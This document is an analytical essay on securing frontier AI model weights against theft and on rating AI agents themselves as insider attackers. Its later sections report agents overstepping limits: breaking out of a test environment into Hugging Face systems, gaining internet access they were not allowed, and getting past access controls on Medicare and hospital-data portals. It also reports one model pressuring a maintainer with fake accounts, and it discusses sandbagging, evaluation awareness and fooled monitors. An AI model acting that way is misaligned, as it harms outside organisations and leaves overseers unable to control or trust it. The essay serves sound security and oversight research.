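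| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | one broadly capable person | several weeks | up to $10,000 | personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | ten experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million | major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access with far fewer resources |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including spying and physical break-ins | a year | up to $10 million | vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications |
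| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | years | up to $1 billion | state infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The names are only illustrations, and the figures take precedence over them. The figures are much more definite than the IEC scale's "moderate" and "extended" resources, but RAND, like the IEC, simplifies by having skill, money and infrastructure rise together.

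RAND also covers how often attackers can carry out these operations, which the older standards do not cover. The leading nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 ones. These figures don't measure how likely a particular company is to be the target. If its model is among the few things a government wants most, the rarity of OC5 operations does little to reduce its risk.

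### From attackers to controls

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights or get closer to them. Experts scored each one from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for every class of attacker. The score roughly represents the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic security. A countermeasure then goes into the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1. These five examples show how the rule works:

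| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Countermeasures start at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| using a known flaw that the company has not patched | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| finding and using an unknown flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| reading signals that leak from the hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| military takeover of the site | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

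RAND adjusted the results after further discussion with the experts, so the rule is only a starting point. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it:

| RAND SL | What it adds, in outline |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | standard commercial security products, multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
| 2 | weights stored only on servers and encrypted in transit, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
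| 3 | few people with access, software interfaces that make copying hard, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of the weights even while in use, four independent layers |
| 5 | a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, mathematical verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

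The limit on outgoing data works because the weights of leading models take up terabytes. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy a single terabyte, which gives the company time to notice. Some of the experts thought the limit extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

Like IEC 62443, this scheme describes attackers and lists controls, and it relies on expert judgement to connect the two. RAND has the advantage of publishing the scores behind that judgement, so critics can dispute each one. The scores are still opinions, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

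RAND's control lists include attempts by testers to break in, and at SL4 these include attempts to steal the weights. But RAND doesn't specify what result counts as passing, so a company whose testers got in could still have every control on the SL4 list. RAND also defines the levels cautiously. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 ones. RAND says the control lists are not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

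### Two meanings of "capability-based"

RAND's levels describe what an attacker can do, but they don't determine which level a model needs. AI companies usually decide that based on what the model can do, so "capability-based" can refer to either the attacker's capabilities or the model's.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level based on what a model can do, and each level is defined by the attackers it should stop from stealing the weights. Suppose tests show that a new model would give people with low to medium resources enough help with a biological weapon to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. Google recommends security level 2+ for such a model. RAND SL2 should stop most attempts by a capable individual with several weeks and $10,000, and the "+" stands for extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks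 and round-the-clock incident response. If the tests had instead shown that the model could replace any of Google's own AI research teams at similar cost, Google would recommend SL4, which is designed to protect against an institution with 100 specialists and a year to spend.

A judgement about who would steal the model links the two steps. Google stops at 2+ for weapons because the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be as capable as an OC3 group. This assumes that the thief and the user are the same. A criminal syndicate could steal the weights to sell them, or a disgruntled employee could post them online, and then anyone could use them. The smartcard method accounts for this by scoring the first attack separately from its repetition. The extra measures in 2+ partly address the problem, but Google gives no budget or staff figures for the attacker that 2+ should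 stop.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also starts from the model's abilities, with different results:

| What the model can do | Google's recommendation | Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| help people with modest means to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | SL2+ | precautions against opportunistic theft |
| replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | no separate threshold | roughly RAND SL4 |
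| substantially speed up AI research | SL3 | roughly RAND SL4, once AI doubles the pace of progress |
| do the work of whole AI research teams | SL4 | roughly RAND SL4 |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines both senses in one requirement. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must set a security goal that specifies which attackers their protection should stop. They must consider the current and expected capabilities of their models when choosing those attackers. The goal must cover insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state, but companies decide for themselves how strong an attacker to plan for beyond that.

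*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, most of which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. One of the twelve, OpenAI, requires security controls when a model reaches "High" capability under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, but it describes those controls in its own terms instead of using RAND's scale.

### Recommendations, commitments and checks

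Google has not necessarily reached the levels it recommends. It may accept a lower level if rival models with similar abilities have weaker protection, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. It adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not their lists of controls, because it expects the right controls to change.

Anthropic commits to its own standard, ASL-3, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The standard aims for a high degree of protection against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. That covers most of OC3. In its current roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes and expects that the protections will remain sufficient, but that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future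 attackers. This is a more modest claim than meeting RAND's SL3, and much more modest than meeting SL4.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had previously committed to pause development if it could not put the required protection in place before a model reached the next threshold. Since February 2026, the company has treated some of the most demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals. This argument has some merit, because a thief who wants a powerful model can target whichever company protects one least. It is weaker for a company whose model is clearly ahead, since thieves can't get an equivalent elsewhere.

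On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research, basing this on expected models and its overall rate of progress, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Its policy recommends roughly RAND SL4 at that point but doesn't require it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, twenty days after the announcement, the company postponed its newest model by six weeks to develop new protections, and its chief executive said the delay could be longer. Delaying a release gives the company time to improve its safeguards but doesn't by itself prevent theft, because the weights can be stolen as soon as training produces them.

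Outsiders have little evidence for judging these claims. Google runs penetration tests on its infrastructure, and its own governance bodies decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the new 2+ level but criticises the reliance on internal judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on weight security, but according to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust that helps oversee the company could have requested an external review and had not done so when the report came out. The research organisation METR reviewed part of an earlier report, but its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the dangers of automated research rather than weight theft. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case, which is a reason to want similar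 scrutiny of the security claims.

RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and healthcare industries enforce security standards and concluded that a working system needs capable leadership, security requirements, verification and enforcement. RAND's security levels could serve as the requirements, but they do not provide the other three.

### Is level 5 within reach?

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5, the highest security level, was "currently not possible". Off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and some of the necessary equipment did not exist. RAND expected that companies would need help from national security agencies and that some of the work would take years. Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If that is right, companies may need SL5 well before they can achieve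 it.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since set out a design for SL5 data centers that only run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which let information through in one direction only. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity and software they cannot freely change. These limits may be tolerable for running a model but would be much harder on researchers who change their code every day.

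In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research workflows under extreme security, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototype was mostly meant to measure how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, and the company had put less effort into comparable physical security. The prototype is therefore evidence that people can work under such restrictions, but it doesn't show that they would keep a state out.

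In a reply to *The Checklist*, a 2024 essay about what AI safety will require, one reader objected to settling for SL4 because it doesn't cover top-priority operations. If the weights become as valuable as the essay predicted, a company should expect such operations, and even SL5 might be too low. This seems right for models that could automate AI research. SL4 would still help, because a government would have to use one of its few OC5 operations to steal the weights.

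Even if a model's weights are perfectly protected, an attacker can still steal the techniques used to build it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five classes to these techniques. A company can keep weights on a few servers, but a researcher can give away an important technique in a short conversation. A thief who learns the technique still has to pay for training, so this route mainly suits rivals and governments. Under the framework, a company can choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for techniques.

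### Insiders

RAND puts insiders and crime syndicates in the same class, although their strengths differ, because defending against either costs about the same. The SL3 list combines the measures needed for both. A researcher who plans to leave with the weights may have no money and few hacking skills, but already has access that ten outside professionals might spend months trying to get.

This is sensible for planning a budget but awkward for describing what a system resists. A company that could stop every crime syndicate but not a trusted engineer would be above SL2 and below SL3. Google's 2+ partly fills this gap. Anthropic narrowed its claim instead. According to its policy's version history, in May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as those working for a state, from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard covers. It recommends much stricter security for companies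 that automate AI research, including controls on everyone up to the chief executive. Google also relies on its security levels to stop a model from copying itself out, although it notes that RAND did not design them for that.

Some insiders can misuse a model without taking its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Nobody took any weights, so a RAND level would not have covered the incident, because RAND's levels rate protection against theft, not misuse.

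### Levels that age

RAND scored the attacks as they stood in 2024 and warned that some scores might change substantially. The score of 1 for amateurs who look for unknown flaws may already be too low. An OC1 attacker's $1,000 would pay for about twenty runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's $50 run on Zero Energy, although a real amateur would do worse than the institute's testers. If the score rose even to 2, measures against unknown flaws would move from SL2 to SL1 under RAND's rule. A company that had followed the old SL1 list would then no longer meet SL1.

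The classes become ambiguous if AI lets one criminal do the work of ten professionals for $10,000. The operation would be OC2 by its budget but OC3 by the number of professionals it is comparable to. RAND's wording favours classifying the operation by what it can do. SL3 would then keep its meaning, but many more people could defeat SL2.

Google keeps the security goal fixed and lets the controls change so that they don't become outdated. This makes a company's security claims harder to check, because outsiders can compare its controls with a list more easily than with a goal. Publishing a dated list of controls alongside the goal would help, although companies have good reasons to keep some details from attackers.

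The security level a model needs can also fall. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. A model that only one company could build may therefore have freely downloadable equivalents a few years later. The original would be just as dangerous, but stealing it would give a thief little that was not already available, so Google's rules would then allow weaker security for it.

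## An AI system rated as the attacker

A company that protects its model weights from thieves may still have to worry about what the model does. Many organisations now run AI agents with access to their code, data and networks, and some agents have taken steps that nobody asked for or allowed. Researchers call it misalignment when an AI system acts in ways its developers or users did not intend.

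In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a warning shot. OpenAI then began a public list of misbehaving agents. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counts 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. OpenAI discovered or disclosed many of them only months later. In one case, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it.

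METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases from several sources. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its permitted scope and concealed something. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased its traces. These counts don't show how often agents misbehave, because METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests, and companies may have missed or kept quiet about others.

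### The five factors for an agent on the inside

Suppose the maker of the door unit uses an AI agent to maintain the software that sends updates to customers' units. The company wants to prevent a hidden change that would let anyone with a certain code open the doors. An outsider would first have to break into the update server, but the agent already has access to it.

**Elapsed time.** The table has no row for the number of attackers, so extra copies of a model add no points. Suppose an attack requires checking 1,000 places in the code for a weakness, at an hour each. One person would need 125 eight-hour days, or about six months (17 points). A thousand copies would finish in an hour (0 points). Extra copies save time only on work that can be done in parallel, not on steps that each depend on the one before.

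**Expertise.** When an attack needs several kinds of skill, the Common Criteria handbook normally counts only the highest. This rule suits people better than models, whose abilities can be very uneven. A model may be an expert at finding software flaws and still fail at a step any technician could do. ENISA accepts that someone can qualify as an expert just by operating complex laboratory equipment, which a model without hands cannot do. But a single model may have expert skill in both cryptography and software attacks. A human attacker would often have to recruit a second specialist, which is why the table gives more points for "multiple experts".

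**Knowledge of the product.** The agent maintains the update software, so it has read the code. The company still classifies the code as sensitive, which is worth 7 points, but those points represent the difficulty of obtaining the code, which the agent already has.

**Window of opportunity** also adds nothing to the rating. The handbook describes unlimited access as access with no risk of detection, and an agent is expected to open the files it maintains. Someone might still notice the hidden change itself.

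**Equipment.** The handbook counts a tool as standard if it is part of the product. An outsider would need special means to imitate the service that marks updates as genuine, but the agent uses that service every day.

With invented but plausible values, the comparison looks like this:

| Factor | Human outsider | Agent that maintains the software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | up to three months (10) | up to a day (0) |
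| Expertise | expert (6) | expert (6) |
| Knowledge of the product | sensitive (7) | already has it (0) |
| Window of opportunity | moderate (4) | part of its job (0) |
| Equipment | specialised (4) | supplied by the company (0) |
| Total | 31 | 6 |

The server would pass AVA_VAN.5 against the outsider, but it fails every level against the agent. An evaluator could even argue for a total of 0, since every copy of the model has the expert skill and the agent doesn't have to find or pay anyone.

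### Crowding at both ends of the scale

The low score is a fair warning, but it doesn't help the company choose between agents. Suppose an older model would need three weeks for the attack, a newer one a day, and the newest five minutes. Their scores would be 10, 6 and 6, so the last two would tie, as the ten-minute and seven-hour jailbreaks did.

Finer time steps would separate these two models, but knowledge, access and equipment would still score zero for any agent with the same job. The total would then measure little more than speed.

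The company could instead rate each model by the hardest attack it can carry out, measured by what a human would need. The ratings would then bunch at the top of the scale instead of the bottom. A software attack that would take a human expert more than six months scores 19 for time and 6 for expertise. That totals 25, which is where the open-ended top band starts. Any model that can carry out such an attack belongs in that band, and so does every stronger successor. Skill tests have the same problem, since success rates on Zero Energy no longer distinguish the two OpenAI models that solved it.

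### Profiles instead of totals

Separate grades preserve more information, as the seven-part vector in IEC 62443 does for a zone's protection. The next table grades two imaginary agents from 0 to 4 on six abilities. The last column describes an attack in which the agent has to break into the update server, persuade an employee to approve the change and work for several days without help.

| Ability | Agent A | Agent B | The attack needs |
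| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| software attacks | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| reverse engineering | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| cryptography | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| deceiving people | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| staying unnoticed | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| long tasks without help | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 8 |

An agent can carry out the attack only if it has enough of every ability:

c₁ ≥ r₁, c₂ ≥ r₂, …, c₆ ≥ r₆

Here c is the agent's grade and r is the grade the attack requires. Both agents have totals well above 8, but neither can carry out the attack alone, because agent A cannot deceive the employee and agent B cannot break into the server. A reader could not tell this from the totals, or from each agent's highest grade, which is 4 for both.

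The company can also use the profiles to choose different precautions for each agent. It might keep agent A away from the server but let it write to staff, and give agent B access to the server but stop it from writing to staff. It should also keep the two from working together, because the pair could carry out the attack by using whichever agent is better at each part. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that agents from separate test runs divided up the work and offered one another their expertise. Copies of a single model gain less from working together, since they can share discoveries and computing time but have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses.

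Profiles have drawbacks too. Agents A and B cannot be ranked by strength, so a certificate could not sum up either of them in one number, and a buyer would have to compare the whole profile with the system the agent will work in. A profile also does not show abilities that nobody thought to include, and each grade is only as reliable as the test behind it. Even so, some researchers base the safeguards a developer must have on a measured profile of a model's abilities, which uses the evidence better than a total would.

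### The owner decides what the attacker starts with

Unlike a bank facing burglars, a company that employs an AI agent can decide what the potential attacker knows and which tools it has. If the maker of the door unit took away the agent's view of the code, its access to the server and its signing tools, those three factors would return to the outsider's values. The total would rise from 6 to 21, enough for AVA_VAN.4, even if the attack still took the agent only a day.

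The rating therefore describes the model's job as much as the model itself. Someone who reads that a system "resists model X" needs to know which permissions the evaluator assumed, and a new permission can immediately make the rating obsolete. Permissions are growing quickly. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) report in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that the US military's AI platform has passed 1.3 million users, and that agents its personnel create there may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

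The access an agent is granted, however, is only a lower limit on what it can reach. Many of the OpenAI agents in the July incident were not supposed to have internet access or to communicate with one another, but they found ways to do both. An evaluator should score what the agent can reach from its starting position, including any access it could gain by breaking a rule. The company gains very little from the 21 points if they depend on a restriction that the agent can get around in an hour.

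The owner's settings can also change how the agent behaves. OpenAI later measured how often a model broke into infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. None of the five factors would reflect this change, because the attack is just as easy with either setup.

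### Copies with the same faults

A thousand copies of one AI model share the same training, so if a certain kind of task leads one copy to overstep its instructions, the same task may well affect hundreds of others that day. A company with 1,000 human employees may have one who would sabotage it, but the other 999 have different histories and grievances, and some of them might report the saboteur. The average number of incidents per year could be the same for both workforces, but the worst day would be far worse with the copies. RAND's class for insiders describes a single employee with legitimate access, so it doesn't cover many copies overstepping their instructions at once.

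Shared faults can also limit an attack. Suppose each of 100 copies has a 5% chance of finding a way into a server. If their chances were independent, at least one copy would succeed 99.4% of the time. If they all have the same blind spot and so succeed or fail together, the figure stays at 5%. The figure for real copies would be somewhere in between, because they start from different tasks and their output is partly random. During the July incident, for example, some agents read about the break-in and declined to take part, while others running the same model carried on.

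Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

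Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to pick models that fail separately. They compared 38 models by how well a compression program could shorten their answers together, which reveals shared patterns in the text. They then measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on other tests, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.09 for the least similar. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 against 0.139). The models in both studies answered questions rather than acting as agents, so the figures are only a rough guide to whether agents would misbehave together.

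This matters when a company has one model check another's work. Suppose two reviewers each miss one dangerous change in 20. Both will miss the same change one time in 400 if their mistakes are independent, but one time in 20 if they share the same fault. The same doubt applies to METR's catalogue, in which Claude Opus 4.7 graded the severity of the incidents. Of the 44 incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on Claude models, and seven of those involved Opus 4.7 itself. Kim and colleagues found that models overrate the answers of weaker models, especially those from the same company. Nobody has shown that models judge misbehaviour with the same bias, but adding a second grader from another company would be an easy precaution.

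### No natural top class

Scales for human attackers can have a top class because human resources are limited. Few organisations, if any, could exceed the staff and budget of RAND's OC5 class, and these limits change slowly. For AI, a top class that starts at "better than the best human team" would also contain every later model, however much those models differed.

An evaluator could tie the class to a date, for example "any model on sale in December 2026, with $1 million of computing". A laboratory could test against that, and readers would know exactly what the result meant. But the class would be out of date by the time many customers relied on the result.

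METR's catalogue instead sorts incidents into four tiers by the oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from agents that stay within their task to agents that resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. These tiers keep their meaning as models improve, because they compare the agent with the owner's defences. Within each tier, though, METR grades overreach by how hard the same act would have been for a human, so that part of the scale will have the same crowding problem as the points table.

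### Attacker, insider or systematic fault

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as finding no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

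For Services Australia, which runs the portal, the agent was an outside attacker without an account or password. An ordinary attack potential rating would apply to the portal without adaptation. For OpenAI, the agent was an insider using a computer and tools the company had provided. The two organisations could therefore score the same event very differently.

US government guidance defines insider risk as harm that someone with authorised access does "wittingly or unwittingly", so it does not require malice. Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models meet this definition in substance, but that most official rules leave them out by referring to a "person" or "personnel". They would extend vetting and continuous monitoring to models. This is sensible, but they go too far in calling the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human staff. Unlike a human employee, a model can run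 as a thousand copies, which can all be retrained at once.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent that behaves well in every test and departs from its owner's intentions only in real use. It concludes that no test before release can detect such an agent. That follows from the definition, but the definition doesn't fit the best-documented cases, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during tests.

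There is also a good case for calling the behaviour a systematic fault in the sense of IEC 61508. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that automated graders probably rewarded OpenAI's agents for undetected cheating, which made them more likely to cheat again. The conditions that triggered the behaviour were also fairly specific. The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they had improvised. Like the software that miscalculates 29 February, the agents went wrong under conditions that engineers could identify afterwards and remove.

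But an AI agent, unlike faulty calendar software, can look for a way around an obstacle. In another of OpenAI's cases, a government website blocked an agent's request for hospital data, and the agent got past the access controls and downloaded 24 years of records. An agent can choose a weak point, adapt to a defence and repeat what works without meaning harm, so the case for grading effort applies whether or not it has anything like intent.

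The standards differ in how easily they can accommodate such an agent:

| Standard | How it would treat the agent | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common Criteria | as a threat agent, a term that already includes computer processes and accidents | the points assume that access and knowledge are hard to get |
| IEC 62443 | as coincidental misuse (level 1) or an intentional violation (levels 2 to 4) | the agent may have expert skill but no clear intent |
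| ISO/SAE 21434 | as the start of an attack path, like a diagnostic port | the rating depends on permissions that the owner can change |
| IEC 61508 | as a systematic fault, or as a malicious act to handle under IEC 62443 | the fault can work around the protection |

IEC 62443 fits AI systems most awkwardly, because level 1 seems sufficient if an owner decides that an agent has no intentions, however skilled the agent is. The owner should instead base the level on the agent's skill and treat its actions as intentional. IEC 61508 is more useful after an incident, because it directs engineers to the design and training that produced the behaviour. A company needs both approaches, the first to build barriers and the second to correct the model.

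Whether a company classes an incident as security or misalignment already affects who learns of it. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed its role the day after making the connection. It regarded another case, involving a wiki, as misalignment similar to examples in its published research. SiliconANGLE reports that the company finds this distinction increasingly hard to maintain. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI says there is no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

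In the Medicare case, OpenAI had documented the break-in internally by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after that. The agency had to check the portal for the same weakness whether the cause was malice or a training error. A duty to notify should therefore start when a company discovers unauthorised access, even if the kind of failure is still unknown.

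## Whether a capability level can replace a judgement of what an AI system is disposed to do

The agent that maintains the door unit's update software could plant a hidden change in it. Whether it would depends on its propensity, meaning how strongly it is disposed to do something it is able to do. The unit's maker might hope to avoid assessing propensity, just as a bank buys a safe without studying the characters of local burglars. If a company's safeguards would stop an agent even when it tried its hardest to cause harm, the company could use the agent without knowing its propensity.

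Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Propensity is hard to establish.
2. Capability can be measured.
3. If safeguards withstand everything a model could do, its propensity does not matter.
4. So assurance should be indexed to capability.

A certificate for the update server would then specify the most capable model the server can resist, and nobody would have to vouch for the model's good behaviour. AI companies already apply part of this reasoning in their capability thresholds.

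An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 shows why propensity is hard to establish. Testers asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

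*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Neither its written reasoning nor its answers to questions reliably predicted what it would do.

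### Inability arguments in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), sorted the arguments that an AI developer can make into four kinds:

| Argument | Claim | What the developer has to know about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| inability | the system cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | its capabilities |
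| control | it cannot cause one given the measures around it | its capabilities and the strength of the measures |
| trustworthiness | it behaves well although it could do great harm | its propensity |
| deference | credible AI advisers assert that it is safe | the advisers' judgement and honesty |

An attack potential rating most closely resembles a control argument, because the laboratory tests a product's protection against an attacker of a stated strength. People who want to tie assurance to capability hope that inability and control arguments will be enough without a trustworthiness argument.

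Doubts that a capability level can replace a judgement of disposition appear early in the safety case literature. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that the first safety cases would argue that a system is unable to cause harm, for which the methods were relatively well established, but that rising capabilities would eventually rule this argument out. Developers would then need the other arguments, which nobody had yet stress-tested in the real world, just as the stakes went up.

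*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) raised the same doubt about control arguments. A control argument assumes that a red team, a group that plays the attacker, can find attacks at least as good as any the model could manage. This assumption becomes hard to defend once the model is about as skilled as human experts. Safety cases for sufficiently advanced systems would therefore have to rely on trustworthiness, which requires the evidence about propensity that the capability argument was meant to avoid.

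Events in 2026 offer some support to both sides. After its incident, AISI concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, which is the argument for safeguards that do not depend on a model's propensities. It still investigated the model's alignment, because people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks unsupervised. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls for developers to build up safety cases step by step for more capable systems, and to let their confidence in safety limit how fast they scale up.

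### Can capability be measured?

A test can prove that a model can do something, but proving that it cannot is harder, because the testers may not have brought out its full ability. Evaluators call the effort to do so elicitation.

Sometimes the gap comes from the version under test. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that when Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, Anthropic serves an answer from the older Opus 4.8 instead. An outside tester with an ordinary account would then partly be measuring Opus 4.8, while a thief who stole the weights could use the underlying model without that substitution.

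Tests can also stop distinguishing between models once scores approach the maximum. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of MMLU, a general knowledge test on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. More broadly, Pachocki thinks it is becoming harder to know exactly how capable models are as they overtake people in more respects.

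A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. To do so, it would need to recognise the test and be disposed to hide its ability. An evaluator who takes a low score at face value is assuming that the model was trying, which is an assumption about its propensities. Measuring capability therefore depends on knowing something about them, which the argument for relying on capability was meant to make unnecessary.

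The first of these conditions is now common. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's own audits used a stricter measure, counting only transcripts in which the model's internal states linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the share of such transcripts rose from 35% for Mythos 5.1 to 43% for Mythos 5.2, and objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about in which direction the awareness changed those choices, or by how much.

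Both figures come from tests of how the model behaves, not how much it can do, so they are stronger evidence that propensity is hard to establish than that capability is. A model that suspects it is in an alignment test can look good by behaving well. In a hacking test, it would have to do well to look good but do badly to look harmless, and the model in the AISI incident tried too hard.

The best remedy for deliberate underperformance is to train the model on the task before testing it, so that training rewards it for using whatever ability it has. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project propose something similar for auditors who suspect a company of hiding its model's abilities. The method needs tasks on which success is easy to score, and there is little to reward if the model never makes a real attempt. Where the method is practical, it makes a low score much stronger evidence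 that the model lacks the ability. Evaluators can also treat every score as a minimum estimate of the model's ability and add a margin.

### Safeguards that must withstand everything

If nothing a model can do would get past the safeguards, its inclinations make no difference, almost by definition. A capability level is also a conditional statement, and it is hard to establish that its condition holds.

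The testers have to imitate an attacker who may be better than they are. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other leading model the firm tried. A red team that had checked the update server with those other models could have missed such flaws, which the agent would have been able to find.

The maker of the door unit could add a safety margin by requiring its safeguards to hold against an agent twice as good at finding flaws as the one it uses, but one minor upgrade could use up that whole margin. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many flaws as Mythos 5.1, though finding twice as many flaws does not necessarily make a model twice as dangerous. Structural engineers can set margins because they know roughly how much load a bridge will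 carry, but nobody knows in advance how much more capable a new model will be.

The testers could also use the strongest available model as the attacker. This removes the gap in skill if the model attacks as well as it can, but a copy of the agent under test may share the agent's faults and hold back.

Capability can also change after the assessment. Someone may give the agent a new tool or let it run longer on each task, and a developer may train it further. The company can list in advance the changes that require a new assessment. This works well for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, but badly for weights that anyone can download, because the people who retrain them have no reason to report it. A new assessment also comes too late if it takes three months and the developer releases a new model every two months.

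Limits on access are more robust, provided the agent can't get around them. But an agent cut off from the update server can't send out ordinary updates either. The company could let the agent write changes and have a person release them, but the safeguard then depends on that person noticing anything that the agent, a very skilled programmer, has hidden in them.

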